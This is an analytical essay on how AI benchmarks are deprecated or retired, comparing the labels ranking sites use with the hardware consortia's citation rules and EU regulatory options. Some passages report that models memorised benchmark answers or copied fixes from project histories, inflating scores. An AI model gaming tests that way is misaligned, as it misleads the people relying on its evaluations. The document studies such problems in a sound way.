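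The entry naming an alternative, SWE-bench Verified, became outdated fastest. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI selected from SWE-bench in 2024 with human reviewers' help. In February 2026, about three months after the invented deprecation would have taken effect, OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), citing faulty tests and contamination. It recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI, while admitting that this was "not perfect". The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, also moved its public dashboard to SWE-bench Pro and explained the change in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

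OpenAI withdrew its second recommendation after 135 days, on 8 July 2026 (the date is from The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. This time OpenAI named no successor and asked others to build one.

SWE-bench Verified was better than the benchmark it replaced, and San Joaquin and colleagues could not have known what would happen to it. But many of its faulty tests were already there in May 2025, and nobody had looked hard enough to find them. The same thing happened with SWE-bench Pro. In February, OpenAI reported that it had found much less contamination in the new benchmark, but it reported no audit of the tests, although faulty tests made up half of its case against the old one.

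The trouble might have been foreseeable, because all three benchmarks take their tasks from the histories of software projects. Developers on those projects write tests to check a particular change, and such tests can reject other changes that work equally well. OpenAI itself named this as a cause in July. Anyone who recommends a successor should therefore test it for every defect that discredited the old benchmark, and be especially suspicious if its creators used the same method.

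Successor benchmarks have also been short-lived elsewhere. Artificial Analysis (2026) added Terminal-Bench 2.1 and τ³-Bench Banking to its index in June as harder versions of two older tests. By October, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the firm's description of its methods, listed both as legacy tests.

If the field is left empty, as OpenAI left it in July, people with no replacement for a familiar number may well keep quoting it. A better entry would say what the successor is, when someone last checked it and what they checked for. The field would also need regular updates, which are easier to make to a status than to a one-off notice. A notice from May 2025 would keep directing readers to SWE-bench Verified indefinitely, whereas the keeper of a status could change the entry in an afternoon.

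### Who has standing to issue a notice

San Joaquin and colleagues would normally let a benchmark's creators decide whether to deprecate it, because the creators know it best. But creators lose interest, run out of money or defend their work, and users may notice sooner that one of the benchmark's assumptions no longer holds. San Joaquin and colleagues would therefore also let third parties such as government agencies, industry groups and public-interest organisations deprecate benchmarks and keep a public list of those they deprecate. They suggest that the European Union's AI Office could keep such a list.

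They illustrate this with a university group that built a test of whether models can help people make controlled chemicals, and a government safety institute that relies on it. In the simplest case, the group deprecates its own benchmark and the institute adds it to a list. In another, the group is out of funding and doesn't answer the institute's request, so after a set period the institute writes the report itself. In the last case, which is urgent, the institute deprecates the benchmark first and tells the group afterwards. The group appeals and offers to fix the flaws, the institute asks for more data sources and newer compounds, and the group produces an improved version. The institute then changes its report to point to that version.

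An appeals process would have at least a contact person, a deadline for the decision and the option to request partial rather than full deprecation. San Joaquin and colleagues also want a board of independent experts. Their three cases run smoothly because the creators are either absent or willing to make repairs. They don't describe what would happen if competent creators believed the institute was wrong, which is when an appeals board would matter most.

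None of the cases involves an AI company either, but the best-known notice of this kind came from one, OpenAI. It sells models that compete on the benchmarks it disowns. It supplied the evidence in the sample report on SWE-bench and created the alternative. A company in that position could denounce a test just after losing the lead to a rival, or keep quiet about the faults of a test it was leading.

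The record for February is not strong evidence of such a motive. Vals AI, which runs most models in the same simple harness, scored OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 75.8% on SWE-bench Verified and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 76.4%, a difference of three tasks in 500. OpenAI had no lead to give up, but it was not far behind either. It was also criticising its own benchmark, and it reported that GPT-5.2 had memorised some of the answers. Such admissions are more credible than accusations against a competitor.

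The July retraction looks more awkward, since it concerned another company's benchmark and came in the same week as the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. That fault differs from the one OpenAI reported, but it supports the same conclusion about the scores.

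Independent testers have interests of their own. Artificial Analysis makes some of the tests in its index, and two of them, AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience, currently account for 30% of the total weight. Each time the firm retires somebody else's benchmark, it has room for more of its own. Its decisions may still be right, but a search for a perfectly neutral judge would probably fail, so the evidence for retiring a benchmark has to be good enough for others to check.

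Anyone, including a competitor, should be free to publish a notice about a benchmark's faults, because readers can examine the faulty tasks for themselves. A deprecation status represents the judgment of more than one party, and most people will see it without reading the evidence, so a company with models on the leaderboard should not assign it. The company could submit its findings to a body that has no models to sell, and the benchmark's creators could appeal the decision.

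### Labels already in use

Three organisations that publish benchmark results already label old or defective tests. They have no shared framework, and a reader has to do something different with each label.

On its page *SWE-bench Verified*, the research group Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still shows the scores. The page mentions an earlier estimate that 5–10% of the tasks contain errors. Its version log records a major upgrade of the harness on 12 February 2026, after which Epoch AI retested the most important models. The page doesn't date or explain the "Flawed" label, and Epoch AI's general guide to the site warns about contamination without defining the label, so readers can conclude only that the scores need caution.

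Epoch AI itself still uses deprecated benchmarks. Its *Included benchmarks* lists SWE-bench Verified among the 59 benchmarks that feed its overall index of model capabilities. This is close to deprecation in the software sense, where a feature is discouraged but still available. It may also be reasonable, since a test with some faulty tasks can still help separate weak models from strong ones. But readers of the index won't see the deprecation label.

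Vals AI is more explicit about the same benchmark, which it labels "Archived Benchmark". It gives saturation as the reason, states that "we no longer run this benchmark on new model releases", and keeps the earlier results on display "for posterity". This corresponds well to legacy use on NIST's ladder.

The reason in the notice may be incomplete, however. OpenAI audited the benchmark and judged about 82 of its 500 tasks so faulty that they were extremely difficult or impossible to pass fairly. The top model on Vals AI's list scored 97.0%, so it failed only 15 tasks and must have passed at least 67 of those 82. It may have memorized the original fixes or guessed requirements missing from the task descriptions, or the audit may have been too pessimistic. Readers who see only that the benchmark is saturated will probably conclude that the model has mastered the tasks. Epoch AI's label for the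 same benchmark, "Flawed", will make readers more doubtful, but neither label mentions contamination.

Artificial Analysis lists 14 tests under the heading "Legacy Evaluations." One is GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, which Artificial Analysis (2026) removed from its index in September because it considered the test saturated. Others are earlier versions of tests that the firm still uses, such as FrontierCode 1.1 and the full Humanity's Last Exam. The word "legacy" covers both saturated tests and superseded versions, which need different treatment.

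Saturated benchmarks don't always end up under this heading either. When Artificial Analysis removed IFBench, a test of how well models follow instructions, from the index in June, it also gave saturation as the reason. But it promised to keep testing new models on it, and IFBench now appears among the firm's additional evaluations. New IFBench scores are therefore part of a series the firm still maintains, though they no longer count towards the ranking.

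These labels show that a deprecation status is practical, since each organisation introduced one without waiting for agreed thresholds or a central authority. But readers have to work out separately whether "Flawed", "Archived" and "Legacy" mean that old scores are wrong, that new scores are unwelcome, or only that a ranking no longer uses the benchmark. A common scheme would settle most of this with a two-line note giving a date, a reason and a stated purpose.

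However, they would not affect the documents where most people see the scores. When Artificial Analysis dropped MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench from its index in January 2026, VentureBeat noted that AI companies had long cited all three in their marketing. San Joaquin and colleagues concede that deprecation "may not be sufficient on its own", and recommend that conferences, industry groups and governments also discourage the use of deprecated benchmarks as a compliance requirement for developers.

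## The case for binding rules on what may be cited

Companies can ignore a deprecation label, so supporters of binding reporting rules want an organisation with the power to refuse a score or penalise anyone who cites it improperly. Consortia that run computer hardware benchmarks have had such rules for years. Their record is encouraging in some respects, but it provides little evidence about whether companies comply with the duty to disclose that a benchmark has been retired.

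### Why developers keep quoting a discredited test

San Joaquin and colleagues blame the survival of bad benchmarks on companies' reluctance to give up a flattering test. Competition adds to that reluctance, because the first company to stop citing the test is the only one at a disadvantage. Its launch announcement lacks a score that its rivals' announcements include, and readers may suspect that the score was bad.

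Suppose two developers each decide whether to quote a score from a discredited benchmark. If only one quotes it, that developer gains an advantage *g* and the other loses the same amount. Anyone who quotes the score also loses credibility, *c*. The table gives the first developer's payoff.

| | Rival quotes the score | Rival leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Developer quotes the score | −c | g − c |
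| Developer leaves it out | −g | 0 |

If *g* is larger than *c*, quoting is the better choice whatever the rival does. Both developers therefore quote the score and each ends up with −*c*, although they would have had 0 if neither had quoted it. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A deprecation notice can end the dilemma by making the score embarrassing to quote, but only if *c* rises above *g*. A binding rule adds a penalty, which has to be larger than *g* − *c*.

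People who favour labels and people who favour penalties are thus partly disagreeing about the size of *c*. A label may be enough if customers and journalists know about the notice and think less of a company that ignores it, but *c* stays close to zero if hardly anyone has heard of it. Developers might also accept a rule that restricts them, because in the model each would be better off if all of them stopped.

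The advantage *g* depends on what is wrong with the benchmark. When the best five models are within two points of each other, a developer gains little from quoting its score beyond avoiding suspicion. On a leaked benchmark, the differences between scores can be large, and the developer with the most to gain may be the one whose training data contained the answers. The case for penalties is therefore stronger for contamination than for saturation. Companies also sometimes disown a benchmark before any rule requires it, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified.

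### How SPEC retires a benchmark

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) is a non-profit that makes computer performance tests. It had more than 120 members when it announced its latest processor benchmark in May (SPEC, 2026), and the committee responsible for it included competitors such as AMD, Arm, Intel and Nvidia.

SPEC's policies for the group that makes most of its benchmarks require a steering committee to approve each retirement (SPEC, 2024). SPEC then publicly announces the date after which it will accept no more results from that benchmark. It recommends six months' notice, but committees can choose between three and twelve months. They can also set a transition period during which anyone who submits a result from the old benchmark must also submit one from the new benchmark.

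SPEC completed one such retirement, of SPEC CPU 2017, in November 2026. The benchmark was still popular, and SPEC had counted more than 51,000 published results in April. Its successor, SPEC CPU 2026, came out on 5 May. Under SPEC's published timetable, companies could submit results from either benchmark until 10 August. From then until 2 November, SPEC would publish a CPU 2017 result only if the company also submitted a CPU 2026 result for the same machine. SPEC said it wanted to fill the new benchmark's results pages. It retired CPU 2017 on 17 November and ended technical support, but kept the old results in a searchable database.

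An AI leaderboard could easily copy the transition period by requiring developers to submit scores on both the old and new benchmarks. A new benchmark is unattractive at first because few models have scores on it, and this requirement would soon increase that number.

Companies can still run CPU 2017 privately without restriction after its retirement, and they can publish new scores outside SPEC's website if they follow SPEC's rules. Under the fair-use rules, which SPEC (2026) last updated in May, "the fact that the benchmark has been retired" must then "be plainly disclosed", along with the fact that SPEC no longer accepts new results. SPEC gives the example of an imaginary company that quotes a score of 527 on SPECjvm 98, a retired benchmark. In a note beside the score, the company explains that SPEC has retired the test and that the number is offered for comparison with older machines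 that some customers may still have.

This general duty applies only to results that SPEC has not already reviewed and accepted, so a company can quote an accepted score from before the retirement without mentioning that the benchmark has been retired. The company must still give the source and the date it looked up the data. For two older processor benchmarks, CPU 2006 and CPU 2000, SPEC has a broader rule that requires the disclosure in "all public use of results". A company quoting an old, accepted CPU 2006 score would be safest following the broader rule.

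Some SPEC benchmarks have a stricter rule that SPEC must review a result before anyone publishes it. SPECjAppServer2004, a test of business software servers, was one of these. SPEC stops reviewing results when it retires a benchmark, so nobody may publish new scores from these benchmarks after that. SPEC also forbids direct comparisons between major releases of a benchmark, but it allows historical trends if writers make clear that these are approximate.

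The gap in the general duty would matter less for AI than for hardware. An AI launch announcement mostly reports fresh scores for a new model, which are the kind SPEC's rule covers. If a developer ran its new model on SWE-bench Verified today, an equivalent rule would require it to state the benchmark's status next to the result.

### TPC's historical results and MLPerf's rounds

The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), which makes benchmarks for database systems, is stricter about new results. Under its policies, nobody may publish further results from a benchmark once TPC has declared it obsolete (TPC, 2024). Its website still lists obsolete benchmarks, such as TPC-A and TPC-W.

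TPC is slower to deal with existing results. Six months after a benchmark becomes obsolete, an administrator changes the status of its results to "Historical Result". After another 120 days, anyone who cites such a result has to state clearly that it is on the historical list. A company can therefore cite results from an obsolete benchmark for about ten months without saying so. That is tolerable for databases, but leading AI models rarely stay current for ten months.

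The label "historical" is also ambiguous, because it can mean that the benchmark is out of date or only that the tested system is. After three years, a result from a benchmark still in use becomes historical too, unless the company confirms that the system is still available and meets the pricing rules.

TPC's fair-use rules cover publicity that is "actively in use", a provision that would also be useful for AI system cards. A company need not correct a clearly dated press release from the previous year that followed the rules at the time, but if it refers to that release in a new announcement, the release counts as active again. Under a similar rule for AI, old system cards could stay as they are, but a developer that relied on one in a new announcement would have to disclose the benchmark's status.

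MLPerf is closer to AI in subject matter. MLCommons, an industry consortium, uses it to measure how fast computers train and run AI models, so it ranks the computers rather than the models. MLCommons publishes results in numbered rounds and replaces tests between rounds. In the June 2025 training round, for example, a test based on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B replaced one based on GPT-3.

MLPerf relies on version numbers to keep old and new results apart. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require anyone who cites a score to give the benchmark's name and version, and allow comparisons only with scores from versions that MLCommons lists as compatible. They do not require anyone to say that the organisers have dropped a test, so a reader who sees "v0.5" has to know, or find out, that this version is old.

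The guidelines do require companies to write "unverified" next to every score that MLCommons has not checked, and to repeat this in a footnote. AI developers could adopt this rule even if nobody agreed on which benchmarks to retire, because many of the scores they announce come from their own tests.

### Whether the consortia enforce their rules

All three organisations can punish violations. SPEC's fair-use rules mention only that a process for penalties exists, but SPEC's *Restated Corporate Bylaws* (2021) allow two-thirds of the directors to expel a member for serious violations of its licences or testing rules. TPC can currently fine a member $500 to $2,000 for a major violation, or $1,000 to $10,000 if the member committed another major fair-use violation in the previous four years. TPC can also issue a press release about the violation or begin expelling the member. MLCommons gives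 offenders three business days to take material down and can bar them from submitting results.

They have used some of these powers against large companies. TPC's *Transaction Processing Performance Council Reprimands Oracle Corporation* (2009) announced that the council had fined Oracle over a newspaper advertisement. The fine was $10,000, according to eWeek's *Oracle Fined, Reprimanded for Unsubstantiated Benchmark Claim in Ad* (2009). A news report reposted on Slashdot adds that Oracle had hinted at a score for a system without submitting any result. The report describes TPC's fines as infrequent and lists the previous one as $5,000, against Microsoft in 2005.

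Nvidia's case shows how slow the process can be. In June 2020 the company announced that its machines had run a TPC data-analysis benchmark 19.5 times faster than the previous record on a large dataset, and 37 times faster on a smaller one. Datanami's *TPC Accuses Nvidia of Violating Rules in Benchmark Test* (2021) reports that TPC objected publicly seven months later, in January 2021. Nvidia had rewritten the test's queries and compared its unofficial figures with official ones. The head of the responsible TPC subcommittee also understood that Nvidia had left out two of the three parts of the test. Nvidia denied wrongdoing and said it was working on an official submission.

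SPEC has also acted against gaming. It invalidated more than 2,600 results for Intel processors over what it considered an optimisation aimed at one workload, according to TechRadar's *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results*. SPEC's policy in such cases is to replace the score with "NC", for non-compliant, and to put the reason at the top of the results page, so anyone who follows a link to the old score finds the correction.

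None of these cases involved a retired benchmark, and there is no well-known case of SPEC or TPC punishing a company for failing to disclose a retirement. Companies may comply because disclosure takes only one sentence. Or they may have little interest in quoting retired tests, because people buying new servers want scores from current ones. The second explanation would make the precedent less useful, since AI developers do want to quote old tests. The consortia have shown that competitors will accept rules about citing scores and that an organiser can act against a powerful company, but not that a duty to disclose retirement reduces citations.

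The fines are also small. In the earlier model, a penalty works only if it exceeds *g* − *c*, and $10,000 is negligible beside the value of a successful AI launch. Public embarrassment is probably a stronger deterrent. TPC names the company in a press release and explains what it did wrong, which raises *c* for that company and perhaps for others considering the same thing.

### What AI benchmarks lack

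The consortia own their benchmarks and hold trademarks on the names, which others may use on certain conditions. SPEC also sells its software, charging new commercial users $3,000 for CPU 2026, and buyers who publish results must follow the licence and the rules.

A trademark alone gives limited protection, because trademark law generally allows people to use a name to refer truthfully to what it names. TPC seems to recognise this limit, since it requires its members and anyone who submits a result to follow the fair-use rules but only "requests" that the press, analysts and other outsiders do so. According to TPC (2019), members accept the rules and the fines as a condition of membership.

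Membership also gives companies a reason to cooperate. To publish a result on SPEC's website, a company must let a committee of competitors review it, normally for two weeks. The main reviewer should not be a supplier of technology that affects the result. SPEC also stops accepting results on an old benchmark from all companies on the same day. This deals with the prisoner's dilemma more directly than a fine, because no company has to give up the old test before its rivals do.

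Popular AI benchmarks have few of these controls. Most are free to download under open licences that do not restrict how people report scores. A university group that built a benchmark may have no trademark and no money for lawyers. Developers run the tests themselves and publish the results on their own websites, so nobody can reject a submission. The leading developers also have no joint committee to decide when they will all stop using a benchmark.

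AI developers could form a similar consortium, but an agreement among competitors about what to publish might draw attention from competition authorities. To address this risk, SPEC's bylaws prohibit members from discussing prices, production volumes or markets, and leave each member free to use other benchmarks. An AI consortium could adopt the same safeguards. A harder problem is that its largest members would vote on tests that favour some of them over others. SPEC's members do this too, but they have a long history of reviewing each other's work.

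Private benchmarks are an exception, because developers need the maker's cooperation to get a score on hidden questions. The maker can stop testing new models after retiring the benchmark, and it can make access conditional on how developers report the results. The move towards hidden tests therefore gives benchmark makers some of the power that SPEC has. But outsiders can't inspect hidden questions for faults, so they have to rely on the maker to notice when a test should be retired.

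### Who could refuse a score

Conferences are the most obvious bodies to enforce rules on research papers. Under the code of ethics of NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, authors should not use datasets that the creators have withdrawn, except to audit or criticise them. Reviewers can raise a violation before the conference accepts a paper. But the rule was written with training data and harm to people in mind, and it applies only to withdrawn datasets, so it would not cover a saturated benchmark that is still online. Conferences also don't control launch announcements.

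Several ranking sites already leave some benchmarks out of their calculations. A site could go further and refuse to list a developer that keeps advertising scores from retired tests, much as MLCommons can bar offenders from its reviews. But a ranking without one of the leading models would be little use to readers, so the threat would not be very credible.

Large customers may have more influence. A government department could use a tender to say that it will disregard scores from certain benchmarks, or to require bidders to disclose a benchmark's status. NIST's draft practices for benchmark evaluations are voluntary, but a customer could write parts of them into a contract.

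Advertising law is another possibility, and it needs no new institution. Many countries prohibit misleading claims even when each statement is literally true. A company that advertised a score from a leaked benchmark could say that it had reported the result accurately, but that defence would be weaker if a public notice had already explained why the score was inflated. A court or regulator could use the notice as evidence when imposing a penalty.

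The strictest idea comes from San Joaquin and colleagues, who suggest that blocking access to models that developers tested on deprecated benchmarks could speed up the retirement of bad tests. This goes too far, because a developer might run a deprecated benchmark alongside ten good ones, and blocking the model would punish the developer for the extra test. Refusing to count the score would be more proportionate.

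### A European list of deprecated benchmarks

San Joaquin and colleagues also set out how binding rules might work in the European Union. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, would regularly review the benchmarks that developers use to measure safety-critical abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. It would look at the scores in model cards (public documents that describe a model), study published criticism, test models itself or consult experts. For less urgent risks, it could accredit other organisations to do this.

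When the AI Office deprecated a benchmark, it would notify national authorities and the affected AI programmes. Developers selling models in the EU would then have to update their model cards and technical reports by a deadline. If these documents gave version numbers, users could check them against the current list.

This duty would be stricter than anything SPEC or TPC requires. SPEC does not ask companies to revise a dated claim when later results overtake it, and TPC leaves old press releases alone unless companies reuse them. Stricter rules make sense for safety because people may rely on a model card for as long as the model is on the market, whereas few people act on an old advertisement for a server.

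The legal basis is weaker than the blueprint suggests. San Joaquin and colleagues say Article 15(2) of the AI Act gives the AI Office a mandate to manage evaluations of high-risk models. Under that paragraph as adopted in 2024, the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods for high-risk systems, in cooperation with other organisations. The paragraph does not empower it to forbid a benchmark. Article 51(3), which they also cite, allows the Commission to supplement benchmarks for the purpose of deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risk. That article would support a deprecation list that governed the Commission's own decisions, but it would be a weak basis for a rule on what developers may publish.

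Other parts of the Act give the AI Office a stronger legal basis. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The AI Office could reasonably argue that a leaked or badly faulty benchmark does not meet this standard. Article 53 requires developers to keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, up to date and to provide it to the authorities on request, but not to publish it. The Act therefore gives more support to a duty to correct this documentation than to a duty to correct a public model card.

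The penalties are much larger than TPC's. The Commission can fine a developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Such a fine could easily exceed what the developer gains by quoting a flattering score.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety and security chapter calls for rigorous evaluations with valid and reproducible results, but it doesn't list approved or retired benchmarks. The AI Office could still use it to ask a company why a safety argument relied on a test with known faults. This modest version of the blueprint would require no new law, but it would cover only evidence submitted to the regulator, not marketing claims.

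### Slow lists, wrong lists and other channels

Critics of binding rules doubt that an official list could be updated quickly enough. OpenAI's recommendation of SWE-bench Pro lasted only 135 days. SPEC usually gives six months' notice before retiring a benchmark, and a regulator would also have to consult the parties and hear appeals. The regulator could deal with urgent cases by publishing a provisional warning quickly and attaching penalties only after the appeal, but until then the warning would have no more force than an ordinary notice.

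A more serious objection is that a binding list would impose the regulator's mistakes on everybody. If a regulator had followed OpenAI's advice and made SWE-bench Pro compulsory, developers would have spent months reporting scores from a faulty benchmark. If it wrongly retired a sound benchmark, researchers would lose a useful comparison. In both cases, a disclosure rule does less damage than one that forbids a score or prescribes a replacement, because readers still see the number and a developer that disagrees with the regulator can explain why.

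Binding rules also need exceptions for research. SPEC lets academics publish results that do not meet its rules if they mark them clearly, for example with "(nc)" after the score, and it does not restrict private testing with retired benchmarks. An AI rule without such exceptions would obstruct people who study contamination, since they have to run contaminated benchmarks.

Finally, a company barred from quoting a score in its announcement can let it appear elsewhere. An employee can post it on social media, or the company can link to an independent tester's page that reports it. The company can also quote a composite index that includes the retired benchmark, as Epoch AI's index of model capabilities includes SWE-bench Verified. Among the hardware consortia, SPEC permits composites built from its results but forbids anyone to present them as SPEC scores, and TPC requires the words "Derived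 from" before the benchmark's name in published results from an adapted version. These rules prevent confusion about where a number came from, but they cannot stop non-members from repeating it, and a regulator would have the same difficulty with journalists, bloggers and anonymous accounts. A binding rule can cover a developer's own announcements, its tenders and the documents it gives to the authorities, which are the places where a misleading score is most likely to affect a purchase or a safety decision.

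## The case for keeping old benchmarks in use

Some people think formally retiring benchmarks is unnecessary, because developers drop outdated tests anyway, or harmful, because it discourages the use of tests that still work for many purposes. Supporters of labels and supporters of binding rules, by contrast, both assume that an outdated benchmark does harm until somebody acts. Much of the evidence against formal retirement comes from research on other topics.

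### Fading without a notice

Developers gain little from quoting their scores on a saturated test, so they have a reason to switch to a harder one. Launch documents broadly fit this account. In July 2024, The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests* named HellaSwag, GSM8K, WinoGrande and HumanEval as popular benchmarks in the press releases for major models, and MMLU as one of the most cited of all. None of the five appears in the summary table of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in spring 2026. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no reported MMLU or MATH-500 score for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and other leading models.

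In the table below, the accuracy figures up to early 2025 come from *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), and the last column comes from the Mythos Preview summary table.

| Benchmark | Released | Accuracy at release | Accuracy by early 2025 | Mythos Preview summary, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2020 | 48.9% | 92.3% | Absent, but a translated version scores 92.7% |
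| GSM8K | 2021 | about 34% | 96.8% | Absent |
| MATH | 2021 | 6.2% | 94.8% | Absent |
| GPQA | 2023 | 38.8% | 79.7% | 94.5% on the Diamond subset |

Most tests that were near their ceiling by early 2025 were no longer in the results table a year later. GPQA remained, although Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 94.3% was within 0.2 points of Mythos Preview's, a difference of less than half a question on a 198-question test. A translated version of MMLU also remained, and the two models' scores on it were about the same.

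*Benchmark Health Index* (2026) reports the same trend more systematically. It finds that benchmarks widely regarded as saturated appear less often in recent reports on leading models, while "active frontier" benchmarks remain. The second finding is circular, because the study defined "active frontier" benchmarks as those that remain in recent reports. The decline of the saturated group is better evidence, though some tests were in that group because stronger successors had replaced them.

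A ranking can also reduce a benchmark's weight automatically as it becomes less useful. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculates each benchmark's weight by multiplying how well it separates models, how many models have taken it and how recent those models are. When the leading models' scores converge, the first factor falls towards zero, and so does the weight. The old results stay in the database, and nobody has to decide to retire the benchmark. On this measure, the programming tests HumanEval and MBPP lost their weight early, while LiveCodeBench, whose makers keep adding new problems, kept its weight much longer.

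These points apply only to saturation, and tests with other defects do not lose influence in the same way. Leaked test questions can widen the gaps between models, so a formula that favors tests with large gaps may give a contaminated test more weight. Developers have a similar incentive to cite such a test, because they want to show large gains. In the spring after OpenAI disowned SWE-bench Verified, Mythos Preview still led its predecessor by 13 points on that benchmark.

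Benchmarks also fade from use slowly. The 96.8% score on GSM8K dates from 2024, when press releases still regularly cited the test. When a developer stops reporting a score, readers don't learn why. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment* warns that a developer may omit a benchmark because of cost or marketing strategy, and readers couldn't tell whether the real reason was a poor result.

Anthropic handled one omission better. It would normally have reported a score on MMMU-Pro, a test that combines pictures and text, but it found a large fraction of the test's images in its training data, mainly from textbooks, homework-help sites and document collections. It could not determine how much this had raised the score, so it left the score out and explained why on page 188 of its system card. Few readers may see an explanation placed that deep in one company's document, and other developers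 may have collected the same textbooks without checking for the test's images.

### When the scores are wrong but the order is right

A benchmark with unreliable scores may still rank models correctly. The classic evidence comes from image recognition, where researchers spent almost a decade competing on two collections of labelled pictures, ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10, and repeatedly tuned their models against the same public test pictures. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets to see how much of the progress was real. They collected 10,000 new pictures for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10 from the original sources, following the original labelling instructions, and then ran models from across the decade on the old and new sets.

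Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The best model on the old ImageNet test dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. Yet the order hardly changed. AlexNet, the model that had made ImageNet famous, came 64th on both versions. The old leader fell to third place and the model in fourth rose to first, but their new scores were identical to one decimal place. A straight line predicted the new ImageNet scores well:

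new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A model with 80% on the old test would therefore get about 69% on the new one.

Recht and colleagues divided the drop into three parts:

- **Adaptivity gap:** the advantage that models had gained on the old pictures through repeated tuning.
- **Distribution gap:** the difference in difficulty between the old and new pictures.
- **Generalization gap:** random error from the particular new pictures in the sample.

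With 10,000 pictures, random error is about one point, far too small to explain the drop in accuracy on the new test. The later models lost the least, even though their designers had the most chances to adapt to the old test, which is evidence against tuning as the cause. Each point gained on the old ImageNet test corresponded to 1.1 points on the new one, and each point on CIFAR-10 corresponded to 1.7. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate pictures, they recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly.

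In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues that benchmarks contribute rankings to science, rather than scores. He cites ImageNot, a collection of noisy web pictures that matches ImageNet only in size. When its creators trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. On this view, a benchmark whose scores have become unreliable can still be worth keeping.

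Language models weaken the argument because each developer trains on different text. Hardt compares them to students, since a worse student who crammed for the exam may beat a better one who didn't. A model can cram by practising a type of question without seeing the test's answers, so cramming is different from contamination, but it still has a large effect on scores. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt found in a 2025 paper that once they adjusted for such practice, accuracy rose with scale in the same way for old and new models, according to a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems.

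In *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested 61 models from six families on 24 benchmarks, including GSM8K, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. For each benchmark, they trained every model on the same practice examples, used a separate set of questions to choose the best version of each model, and then ran the test. This produced 1,464 trained models. They also tested the models without this training.

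Kendall's τ, the measure used to compare the rankings, is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated rankings give about 0. Without the extra training, the average τ between two benchmarks was 0.52, so, ignoring ties, they agreed on about 76% of model pairs. With the extra training, the average rose to 0.76, or about 88% of pairs. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For NQ-Open, a set of factual questions that had been an outlier, τ rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

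The extra training could have created this agreement artificially, so Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of it in the models before that training. They measured how well each model predicted ordinary text from 2025, which none of the models could have seen. For models not already trained to follow instructions, rankings on this measure closely matched the later benchmark rankings, with an average τ of 0.78. This suggests the extra training revealed a real difference in potential.

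### Why readers cannot rely on the order

The rankings people usually see, such as those in launch announcements, compare models as they are, without equal practice. Under those conditions, the same study by Zhang and colleagues found only modest agreement, even between benchmarks of similar skills. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) found still less agreement in cybersecurity. Two benchmarks for scoring software vulnerabilities ranked the same ten models with a τ of 0.29, and some models moved by five places. For identifying attackers, τ was 0.24. The benchmarks differed in how they extracted answers from a model's output and scored them.

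In some areas, models rank in a similar order on different datasets. *SHELF* (2026) compared 24 embedding models, which convert texts into lists of numbers for searching and sorting, at identifying a text's subject. The order was similar on an artificial collection and on two natural ones. But someone who finds an old score in a launch announcement can't easily tell whether the ranking would be similar on other datasets.

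Hardt accepts that benchmarks combining many language tasks lack the stability of the ImageNet years. Adding weak models to such a comparison can change the order of the top models. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that he considers benchmarks "fundamentally broken" but fixable.

Equal practice is also hard to arrange for the models that matter most. Zhang and colleagues used models with at most 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards. They note that many benchmarks no longer include practice data and that some companies do not make it easy to train their models further.

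The choice of practice data also affects scores. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of several sources. Its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16% depending on the source. They propose a method that needs no practice dataset. It trains the model on a single question with a known answer, then on the benchmark's own questions, rewarding whichever answer the model gives most often. Changing that single question moved the result by less than 1%.

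This method almost eliminated an average gap of 27 points between a base model and its specially trained variants, although variants that had learned from a stronger model kept some advantage. Much of the reported progress in that group therefore came from familiarity with the task. Neither method would correct for leaked answers. A model that had memorised the test would probably keep its lead, because practice would not give other models the answers.

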